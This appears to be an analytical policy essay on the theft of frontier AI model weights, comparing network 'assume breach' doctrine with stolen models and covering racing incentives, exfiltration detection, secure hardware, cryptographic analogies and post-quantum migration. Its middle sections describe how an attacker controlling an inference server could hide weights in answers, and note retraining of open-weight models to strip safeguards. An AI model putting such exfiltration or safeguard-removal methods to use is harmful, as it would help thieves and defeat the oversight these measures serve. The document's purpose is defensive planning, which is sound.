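The twelve-month planners fix 1,000 flaws a month at $5 million a month and finish in a year for $60 million. The no-lead planners hire extra people, fix 3,000 a month at $30 million a month, and finish in four months for $120 million. In this example, each unfixed flaw causes $10,000 of harm for every month an adversary can exploit it.

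| When an adversary gets an equivalent model | Harm under the twelve-month plan | Harm under the no-lead plan | Saving from the no-lead plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | $405 million | $15 million | $390 million |
| After 6 months | $180 million | None | $180 million |
| After 12 months | None | None | None |

For example, the twelve-month planners still have 9,000 flaws to fix after three months. An average of 4,500 flaws are open over the remaining nine months, which adds up to 40,500 months of exposure across all the flaws.

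The no-lead plan costs an extra $60 million, so the risk of theft alone justifies it only if the chance of a theft within three months is more than about 15%. Even the higher of the two-year estimates given earlier, 42%, amounts to only about 7% over three months. But an adversary may also catch up without stealing anything. If there is a 50% chance that someone else builds an equivalent model after six months, the expected saving from that alone is $90 million, which more than covers the extra cost. A 7% chance of an early theft adds about $27 million. The risk of theft strengthens the case for moving quickly, but most of that case comes from how soon competitors catch up.

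Other decisions change too, though some don't.

| Decision | Counting on twelve months | Counting on no lead |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' access to Kestrel | In stages, after full evaluation | As soon as the ability appears, including for allies |
| Public release | Hold back | Hold back until criminals can get something similar |
| Exports of chips | Limit what the rival could use for training | Also limit what it could use to run Kestrel |
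| Safety testing of the next model | Spend some of the lead on it | Seek an agreement with the rival, since there may be no lead to spend |
| Talks with the rival | Can wait for a stronger position | Start now |
| Stronger encryption, DNA screening | Start now | Start now |
| Guarding the weights | Continue | Continue, because the assumption may be false |

Holding back the public release makes sense even if a state has stolen Kestrel, because criminals may not have it. But withholding it from defenders to keep it secret from that state would then be pointless.

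Planners who count on a year's lead should be able to say what they would do with it. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an online essay, asks this of people who favour racing China to human-level AI. Its possible answers include hacking the rival's AI programmes, threatening air strikes, licensing the technology to China and enjoying a year of fast growth. It argues that governments would be unlikely to carry out the drastic options. If officials can't name anything they would do in months seven to twelve that they couldn't do in the first six, they give up little by planning for a shorter lead.

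Aschenbrenner would use the lead time to work on safety. He thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin to get safety right, whereas one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no margin. That makes the no-lead assumption dangerous if officials apply it to everything. If they wrongly assume a theft, patching software faster wastes $60 million, but telling the laboratory to cut its safety tests to stay ahead creates the race they feared. It's sensible to assume no lead when preparing defences, but a decision to speed up research needs evidence that a rival has the model.

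### Does weak security discourage racing?

Some people who worry about an AI race doubt that better protection for model weights is entirely good. If a rival can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening, so both sides have less reason to hurry.

Suppose that being the only country with a very powerful model is worth 100 to its government, that each country gets 40 if both have it, and that a country without it gets nothing. If the country that loses the race to build the model has an 80% chance of stealing it, the winner can expect 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100, or 52, and the loser can expect 32, so winning is worth 20 more than losing. If strong security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the winner can expect 88 and the loser 8, so the reward for coming first quadruples to 80.

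In one online exchange, a participant suggested that it might be best for the major powers to have access to each other's models. He argued that countries that can't see each other's models may assume the worst and speed up, as nuclear powers might if they couldn't count each other's missiles. Others objected that stealing a rival's model, unlike counting its missiles, gives a country the model itself. If that model can do AI research, it also helps the thief build the next one.

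Another participant replied that a government will eventually insist on security, so what matters is when. In his example, a company develops a model that makes AI research ten times faster, for commercial reasons and despite the risk of theft. China steals the model. The American government then secures the laboratory, so later models are safe, but the United States now has to race to stay ahead of a rival whose research has accelerated. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and been better placed to negotiate or slow down.

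Another participant in the exchange gave a numerical example. Suppose the leading country needs eight months at full speed to get from a model that automates most AI research to one far beyond human ability, and thinks a rival with a fifth of the chips might do the same in as little as five. If the rival has already stolen the first model, the leader can't be sure of finishing first even at full speed. If the rival must first spend at least 12 months building its own, the leader has at least 17 months. It could devote half its computing power to safety, take 16 months, and still expect to finish first.

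The case for weak security works only if companies hold back because they expect theft, and if security stays weak until the race is over. There is little sign of companies holding back. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building more capable models with security that reportedly reaches SL3 at best. Security also looks unlikely to stay weak, since a major theft would probably prompt a crackdown. Aschenbrenner predicts one, and expects it to be more painful the longer governments wait. In *AI 2027*, the crackdown comes straight after the theft. The same happens in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures Project story, where the companies accept the new rules and go on racing each other. If governments neglect security, the most likely outcome is that it improves only after a rival has stolen the model it needs, which gives up the lead and keeps the incentive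 to race for the next one.

The sceptics could still be right if no laboratory can ever stop a leading state, in which case money spent on trying would mostly slow research. Their point about visibility also still holds, and it matters for deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher observe that such deterrence needs security good enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for states to see, and sabotage, each other's projects, which would be a difficult level to aim for. But watching a project takes much less data than copying its model. A report on what a model can do fits in a few kilobytes, while even a heavily compressed copy of the weights takes up many gigabytes. A laboratory could therefore limit outgoing traffic tightly enough to make theft very slow, while its government let foreign inspectors see test results under an agreement. The inspectors would still have to make sure they were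 seeing the best model, which the participants in the exchange considered the hardest part.

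## Where does the comparison between a network breach and stolen weights fail?

Officials who assume that an adversary already has Kestrel learned the habit from network defenders. The pump maker's technician assumes that an intruder is on a laptop, but is still trying to protect the drawings. The officials are planning as if the weights have already been stolen, so some of the technician's methods don't work for them.

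### Assuming entry and assuming loss

Network defenders assume an intruder is already inside so that they can prevent loss, so their doctrine doesn't support assuming that an adversary already has a copy of the weights. The evidence for the doctrine doesn't support that assumption either. Mandiant measures how long intruders stay hidden, and Plunkett warned that adversaries would go unnoticed on networks, but neither estimated how often an intruder steals a terabyte of weights.

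A supporter of the comparison could answer that assuming a breach and assuming stolen weights both come from the same method, which is to suppose that a barrier you rely on has failed and ask what would still limit the damage. If the network boundary fails, the answer is segmentation. If an attacker reaches the segment that holds the weights, the answer is limits on outgoing traffic. If those limits fail too, the answer is fixing the software that a thief might attack with the model.

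The reasoning is the same, but each time it is repeated it assumes a less likely event. Suppose that in one year an intruder has a 60% chance of entering a laboratory's network, a 30% chance of getting from there to the weights, and a 50% chance of then getting a copy out. The chance of losing the weights that year is only 9%. Over ten years it grows to 61%, if nothing improves and the years are independent. Planning for loss can still be worthwhile because the harm is so large, but not on the grounds that loss this year is inevitable.

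The people who have to respond are also different. The technician can divide up the pump maker's network without asking anyone outside the company. After a weight theft, much of the work falls to software companies, hospitals and government departments that have no connection with the laboratory. Someone has to tell them what the stolen model can do, a task that a network defender never has.

### What a defender can take back

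After a break-in, a defender can evict the intruder, change the passwords and rebuild damaged machines from backups, but none of this affects a model that has already been copied. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly contrasts closed models, which a developer can patch or withdraw after discovering a hazard, with published weights, which can spread quickly and irreversibly and whose use nobody can monitor centrally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the risks as spreading irreversibly across borders once weights are out.

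Both documents discuss weights that developers release on purpose, whereas a thief who keeps quiet may hold the only stolen copy. Police could in principle seize that copy from a criminal, or a government could negotiate with another state to have it deleted. But nobody could verify that the thief had kept no other copy.

The best reply is that network breaches are less reversible than this contrast implies. The State Department can't take back the 60,000 emails that Storm-0558 copied. Even eviction is difficult if the defender doesn't know how far the intruder got. In response to Plunkett's speech, Securosis' *NSA Assumes Security Is Compromised* asked how defenders would work out the damage from incomplete evidence, and whether they could recognise source code that an intruder had altered. Microsoft had the same problem in 2023, when it considered 46 explanations for its lost key and couldn't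 confirm any.

A network defender can, however, revoke stolen passwords, which are valuable only because the defender's system accepts them. Banks can similarly cancel stolen card numbers, such as those taken from Target. But stolen drawings, emails and weights stay useful to the thief whatever the victim does. This makes stolen weights different from stolen passwords, but not from most other stolen data.

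Stolen weights are worse than stolen emails because the thief can alter them and use them to produce new work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Gekker and colleagues add that this takes relatively few training examples and leaves the model's abilities intact. But stolen weights lose their advantage within months, while a stolen fingerprint stays valid for life.

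A government can therefore still reduce the harm after a theft if it acts quickly. Suppose a stolen model does 10 units of harm a month at first, and the rate falls steadily to zero over seven months as other models catch up, for a total of 35 units. A response that halves the remaining harm prevents about 9 units if it takes effect after two months, but only about 3 units after four months.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest for harm that lasts. If a thief uses the model to make a dangerous virus, the virus remains a threat after the model becomes obsolete. Governments have to prepare for this kind of harm before the theft.

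### A compact file that has to be readable

The pump maker can give each engineer the drawings for only one project. If it has twelve equal projects, an intruder on one engineer's laptop gets about 8% of the drawings. A laboratory can't divide a model this way, because the machine that answers a customer's question needs all of the weights and usually has to decrypt them. If the laboratory runs 1,000 such machines, separating them from each other still leaves the whole model within the blast radius of each one.

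This is a real weakness, but the size of the file helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) analyses a case in which an adversary completely controls the server that runs the model and tries to send the weights to an accomplice outside. The defender benefits because the weights are large and the server's work is predictable, since it multiplies matrices and sends out text. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of daily customer requests, which create a stream of traffic where the attacker can hide the stolen data.

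Predictable work is easier to check. A trusted machine could repeat a sample of the calculations and flag any answer that the model was unlikely to have produced. A thief who hides 100 bytes in each answer would have to tamper with 1.25 billion answers to steal the 125 GB compressed copy described earlier. If the laboratory rechecks one answer in a million, it will recheck about 1,250 of these. Even if each check has only a 1% chance of noticing the tampering, the laboratory should expect 12 or 13 detections, and the chance of none is about four in a million.

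This works only if the checks raise few false alarms, which is harder because chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice. The 2025 analysis also excludes thieves who send the weights out through an employee's laptop, steal the hardware, or encode information in the timing of the server's replies. Still, the pump maker has no comparable protection, because an intruder could send out a drawing in a single message.

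Better hardware could also let a model run without letting an intruder read its weights. Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside. It would have no operating system for an intruder to take over, and would accept only the few commands needed to run the model. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

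No laboratory can buy such a device yet. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing hardware that resists tampering by a state will take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to take several years. The device also wouldn't stop someone from using the model's answers to train another model. The proposed design stores weights in memory that can be written only once, so it wouldn't suit training, which changes the weights constantly. A laboratory's newest model would therefore need other protection during training.

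Segmentation helps less with weights than with drawings, but only once an intruder reaches a machine that runs the model. The weights may be harder to protect from someone who controls the servers, but easier to protect from someone who has taken over an ordinary employee's laptop, because few staff need the file.

### Many small breaches and perhaps one theft

Network defenders can learn from repeated breaches. Mandiant investigates enough intrusions to compare them from year to year, and most victims survive to improve their defences. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model. If the first confirmed case involves a very dangerous model, defenders may learn what they should have done only after the worst harm has happened.

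A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five leading laboratories have each operated for four years without a known theft, for a total of 20 laboratory-years. If each laboratory had a 14% chance of theft every year, the chance of such a record would still be about 5%. If half of all thefts stayed secret, the chance would be the same with an annual risk of 28%.

Laboratories can make up for some of this with exercises. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial red team can fully simulate the most capable states, so they suggest giving testers a head start, such as an employee's login, the access an unknown software flaw would provide, entry to the building, and detailed knowledge of the system. Government testers could add what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. A laboratory might then have two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks to fix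 a less urgent one before the testers try again.

These exercises test the protection of the weights, but they show little about what would follow a theft. Open-weight models offer some evidence, because anyone can study how people use and alter them. But a state with a secret copy of a stronger model would behave differently from the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds little concrete evidence about the effectiveness of measures to make society more resilient to AI. Planning for the aftermath of a theft therefore depends much more on judgement than network defence does.

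Defenders could learn from a theft before one causes a catastrophe. A state might first steal a model of modest ability, and if the victim noticed and told others, they could all learn a lot from the case. But a theft can go unnoticed, so a thief could succeed several times before the first known case.

### The thief's data centre

Network defenders control the machines that an intruder is trying to use, so they can log connections, plant fake passwords, disconnect a suspect laptop and, if necessary, shut down the whole network. They rely on these powers to respond before the intruder gets further. But if a thief runs a stolen model in their own data centre, the laboratory can't see what they do with it or interrupt them.

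The best reply is that many harmful uses of the model bring the thief back onto someone else's network. If the thief uses it to attack a bank, the attack reaches machines the bank controls, and the bank can assume breach in the usual way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups protective measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help with recovery, or adapt society to later shocks. Among its familiar examples for cyberattacks, multifactor authentication resists attacks, segmentation helps absorb them while backup systems keep essential services running, offline backups help with recovery, and incident reports help organisations adapt.

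Assume breach can therefore protect the laboratory before a theft and the thief's targets afterwards. It doesn't affect uses that stay inside the thief's country, such as AI research, weapons research or surveillance of citizens, though a shortage of chips may limit them.

The targets are also much harder to organise than a laboratory. The benefits of resilience are spread widely, so each organisation has an incentive to spend too little. According to the report, Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect social systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but known resilience spending is still small compared with AI investment, according to the report.

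Targets also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A well-defended bank may likewise have to close because its electricity supplier was less careful. Government planning therefore matters more here than in ordinary network defence, where one company can do much of it alone.

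### Forecasts and reluctance

Planners can also mistake the assumption of a breach for a prediction and cut spending on prevention. They can avoid this by basing budgets on their actual estimates of entry and loss.

Some laboratories may have the opposite problem. In the online debate about RAND's highest security level, someone asked the sceptic whether it would be better to focus on reducing the harm after a theft. He tended to agree, but thought developers were unlikely to do it because they would have to accept that their preventive measures would probably fail. That may help to explain why no frontier developer has published a theft drill. But a developer can prepare for a theft without believing that one is likely, as cryptographers have long done.

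### Ciphers that the enemy has captured

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a study of military ciphers. Armies had to give their cipher systems to many people in the field, and the enemy could capture a system there. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, reproduce his six requirements for a good system. The second is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". The third requires, among other things, that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like, a condition that Gantmann and Akhawe say people often forget. The key is the secret setting that determines how the system scrambles a message.

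Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, treats a cipher as a set of possible transformations, with one for each key:

*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*

Here *M* is the message, *E* is the scrambled text and *i* is the key the sender chose. The enemy knows every transformation in the set and how likely the sender is to choose each one, but not which one the sender chose.

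Shannon considered the objection that an enemy often doesn't know what system the sender is using. He answered that the choice of system can be counted as part of the key. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. If the enemy must consider three types of cipher with that many keys each, the total rises to 12 × 10²⁶. Keeping the type secret therefore only triples the possibilities, while adding one more letter to the alphabet would multiply them by 27.

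He also answered that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because an enemy will eventually discover the system. This combines a design rule with a forecast, much as CISA does for networks, but the rule applies even if the forecast is wrong. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that the designer has to treat the method as public while creating it but doesn't have to publish it.

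Cryptographers can tolerate an enemy learning their method because they can still change the key. A new key protects later messages, but not earlier ones that the enemy can already read. Changing it often matters because a key can sometimes be identified from very little text. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of scrambled English are in theory enough to identify the key of a simple letter-replacement cipher.

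A laboratory can apply the same principle to stored weights by encrypting them and keeping the key elsewhere. If the encryption is sound, a thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot run the model. Once the thief has a readable copy, changing the key does not make that copy unreadable. Shannon describes an equivalent case, a cipher with only one possible key, and concludes that it provides no secrecy.

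The closest equivalent to changing a stolen key is training a better model, but that may take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas changing a key costs almost nothing. Cryptographers often conclude from Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should depend only on secrets that are easy to replace. By that standard, a country has a badly designed defence if its safety depends on nobody else having its best model. It would do better to make its banks, power stations and DNA suppliers able to withstand an adversary who has the model.

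A few parts of an AI service can be replaced after a theft, as a key can. The classifiers that screen questions and answers are much cheaper to replace than the main model, so a laboratory could keep a spare set ready. This would protect the laboratory's public service, but the thief's copy of the main model would have no classifiers.

### Messages that an adversary has already recorded

The American government has made a similar assumption about encrypted messages. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break many common forms of encryption. No such computer is known to exist, but the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, cites the risk that adversaries are collecting American data now to decrypt it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying adversaries are already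 doing this.

The government can't get the recorded messages back, so it is changing how it encrypts future ones. It plans to use post-quantum cryptography, which researchers believe even quantum computers can't break. The order requires agencies' most important systems to switch by the end of 2030 for exchanging encryption keys, and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent something. It makes sense to switch key exchange first, because an adversary can record a message today and read it years later, but can't forge a signature until the quantum computer exists.

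The Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs civilian agencies to prioritize systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. It also requires cryptographic agility, the ability to switch to another encryption method with little disruption. One way to do this is to put the choice of method in a settings file, so that administrators can change it without new software. This could matter soon because Anthropic says, according to CBS News, that it has found a method quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, though the threat is still largely hypothetical.

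A worked example shows how much a government can still save. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 sensitive files a year, each file must stay secret for ten years, and an adversary can break the old encryption from 2035. If the agency switches at the end of 2030, the files it sent from 2026 to 2030 are exposed:

| Year sent | Years of secrecy still needed in 2035 | Exposure, in file-years |
|---|---|---|
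| 2026 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 2029 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 2030 | 5 | 5,000 |

The total is 15,000 file-years. Switching two years earlier would remove the last two rows, or 60% of the exposure, even though the adversary would keep everything it had already recorded. Similarly, a laboratory that loses one model can still protect the next, because the theft doesn't give the thief the weights of later models. Better security may matter more for the successor if it is more capable.

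The comparison is weaker on timing. An adversary with encrypted messages has to wait for a quantum computer to read them, so the victims may have years to prepare. A thief with readable weights might have the model running within weeks. If the thief has only an encrypted copy, the delay helps the laboratory, because a model stolen in 2026 will probably be long out of date by the time a quantum computer can decrypt it. Weights will rarely still be dangerous after ten years, whereas diplomatic secrets may be.

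CBS News also points out that thieves could target any codebreaking methods that AI companies discover. Such a method might fit in a short document, so limits on outgoing traffic would do almost nothing to protect it. If someone stole it, the only remedy would be for everyone else to change their encryption. Government planners should therefore plan as though an adversary will soon know any such method, even if they are fairly confident the weights are safe.

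### Operations that will become public

An organisation can also assume that its secrets will come out and choose its activities accordingly. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, the security expert Bruce Schneier described in *The NSA's New Risk Analysis* how the agency used a group of servers called FOXACID to break into targets' computers. He reports that the agency matched the attack to the target. It might use a rare, undisclosed software flaw against a valuable target, and an already public one against a less important target who might notice. Operators also had detailed rules about when to stop.

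Schneier thought the agency was good at weighing the risk that a target would discover an operation, but had ignored the risk that its programmes would become front-page news. He advised it to assume that all its operations would become public, "probably sooner than it would like", and to choose them accordingly. The agency could not change what people had learned from a leak, but it could decide beforehand which operations were worth having.

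Suppose two operations are each worth 10 units to the agency, but exposure would do 30 units of damage in the first case and 4 in the second. At a 10% chance of exposure, their expected values are 7 and 9.6, so the agency would approve both. If it assumes exposure, the values are −20 and 6, and it would drop the first. It should do so only if it thinks 10% is far too low, as Schneier did. Assuming exposure is useful for finding the operations that depend on secrecy, but the agency shouldn't decide on every operation that way.

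The assumption could also lead organizations to avoid oversight. One reader of Schneier's essay predicted that the agency would make its murkier work deniable by passing it to contractors with little oversight. A laboratory that worries about theft could make a similar mistake by hiding risky models from outside evaluators.

For model weights, the equivalent choice is what to train and how long to keep it. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers carefully filter a model's training data and, before releasing its weights, test it for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm. A laboratory that expects theft has the same reasons to take these steps with a model it never intends to release. If the developer leaves detailed information about making viruses out of the training data, a thief can't recover it simply by undoing the safety training.

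Filtering works only if the laboratory does it before training, and a thief who has the missing information could still add it through further training. Filtering is more promising for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a developer can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that has to be good at programming.

A simpler precaution is to delete a risky model after use. Suppose a laboratory needs a version without safeguards for two weeks of testing, and keeping it for a year would carry a 10% chance of theft. If the risk is constant over time, deleting the model after two weeks cuts that chance to about 0.4%. If a theft would cause 100 units of harm, the expected loss falls from 10 units to 0.4. Tests worth 5 units are therefore worth running only if the laboratory deletes the model afterwards.

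### What carries over

An element of assume breach carries over where the laboratory or the government still controls what it acts on. For example, segmentation can protect the systems around the weights, though not divide the weights themselves, and it can also protect the networks that a thief might attack. In the table, "national strategy" means a government's plan for a theft that has already happened.

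| Element of assume breach | Carries over to | How it applies, or why it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that an intruder has entered | Laboratories | A laboratory can still keep the weights from the intruder. |
| Checking each request and granting least privilege | Laboratories | Very few people need to read the weights. |
| Alarms and decoys | Laboratories | Large transfers and opened decoy files can reveal a theft in progress, but no alarm covers the thief's data centre. |
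| Keeping essential services running and restoring them | National strategy | Hospitals and banks can recover from attacks, but a backup can't make stolen weights secret again. |
| Segmentation | Both, in part | It limits access to the weights, and limits damage on the networks that a thief attacks. |
| Reducing the blast radius | Both | Laboratories can delete risky models, and governments can harden targets and restrict chips. |
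| Acting faster than the attacker | Both | Laboratories must stop the copying before it finishes, and governments must get flaws fixed before the thief exploits them. |
| Attack exercises | Both | Laboratories can test their protection of the weights, and governments can rehearse the response to a theft. |
| Learning from frequent incidents | Laboratories, for break-ins | Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights to learn from. |
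| Evicting the intruder | Laboratories, before the loss | Eviction doesn't remove the thief's copy. |
| Cancelling what the thief stole | Neither | A laboratory can cancel a login but not a model. |
| Moving money from prevention to response | Neither | Nobody can undo the loss, so preparation for theft should add to spending on prevention. |
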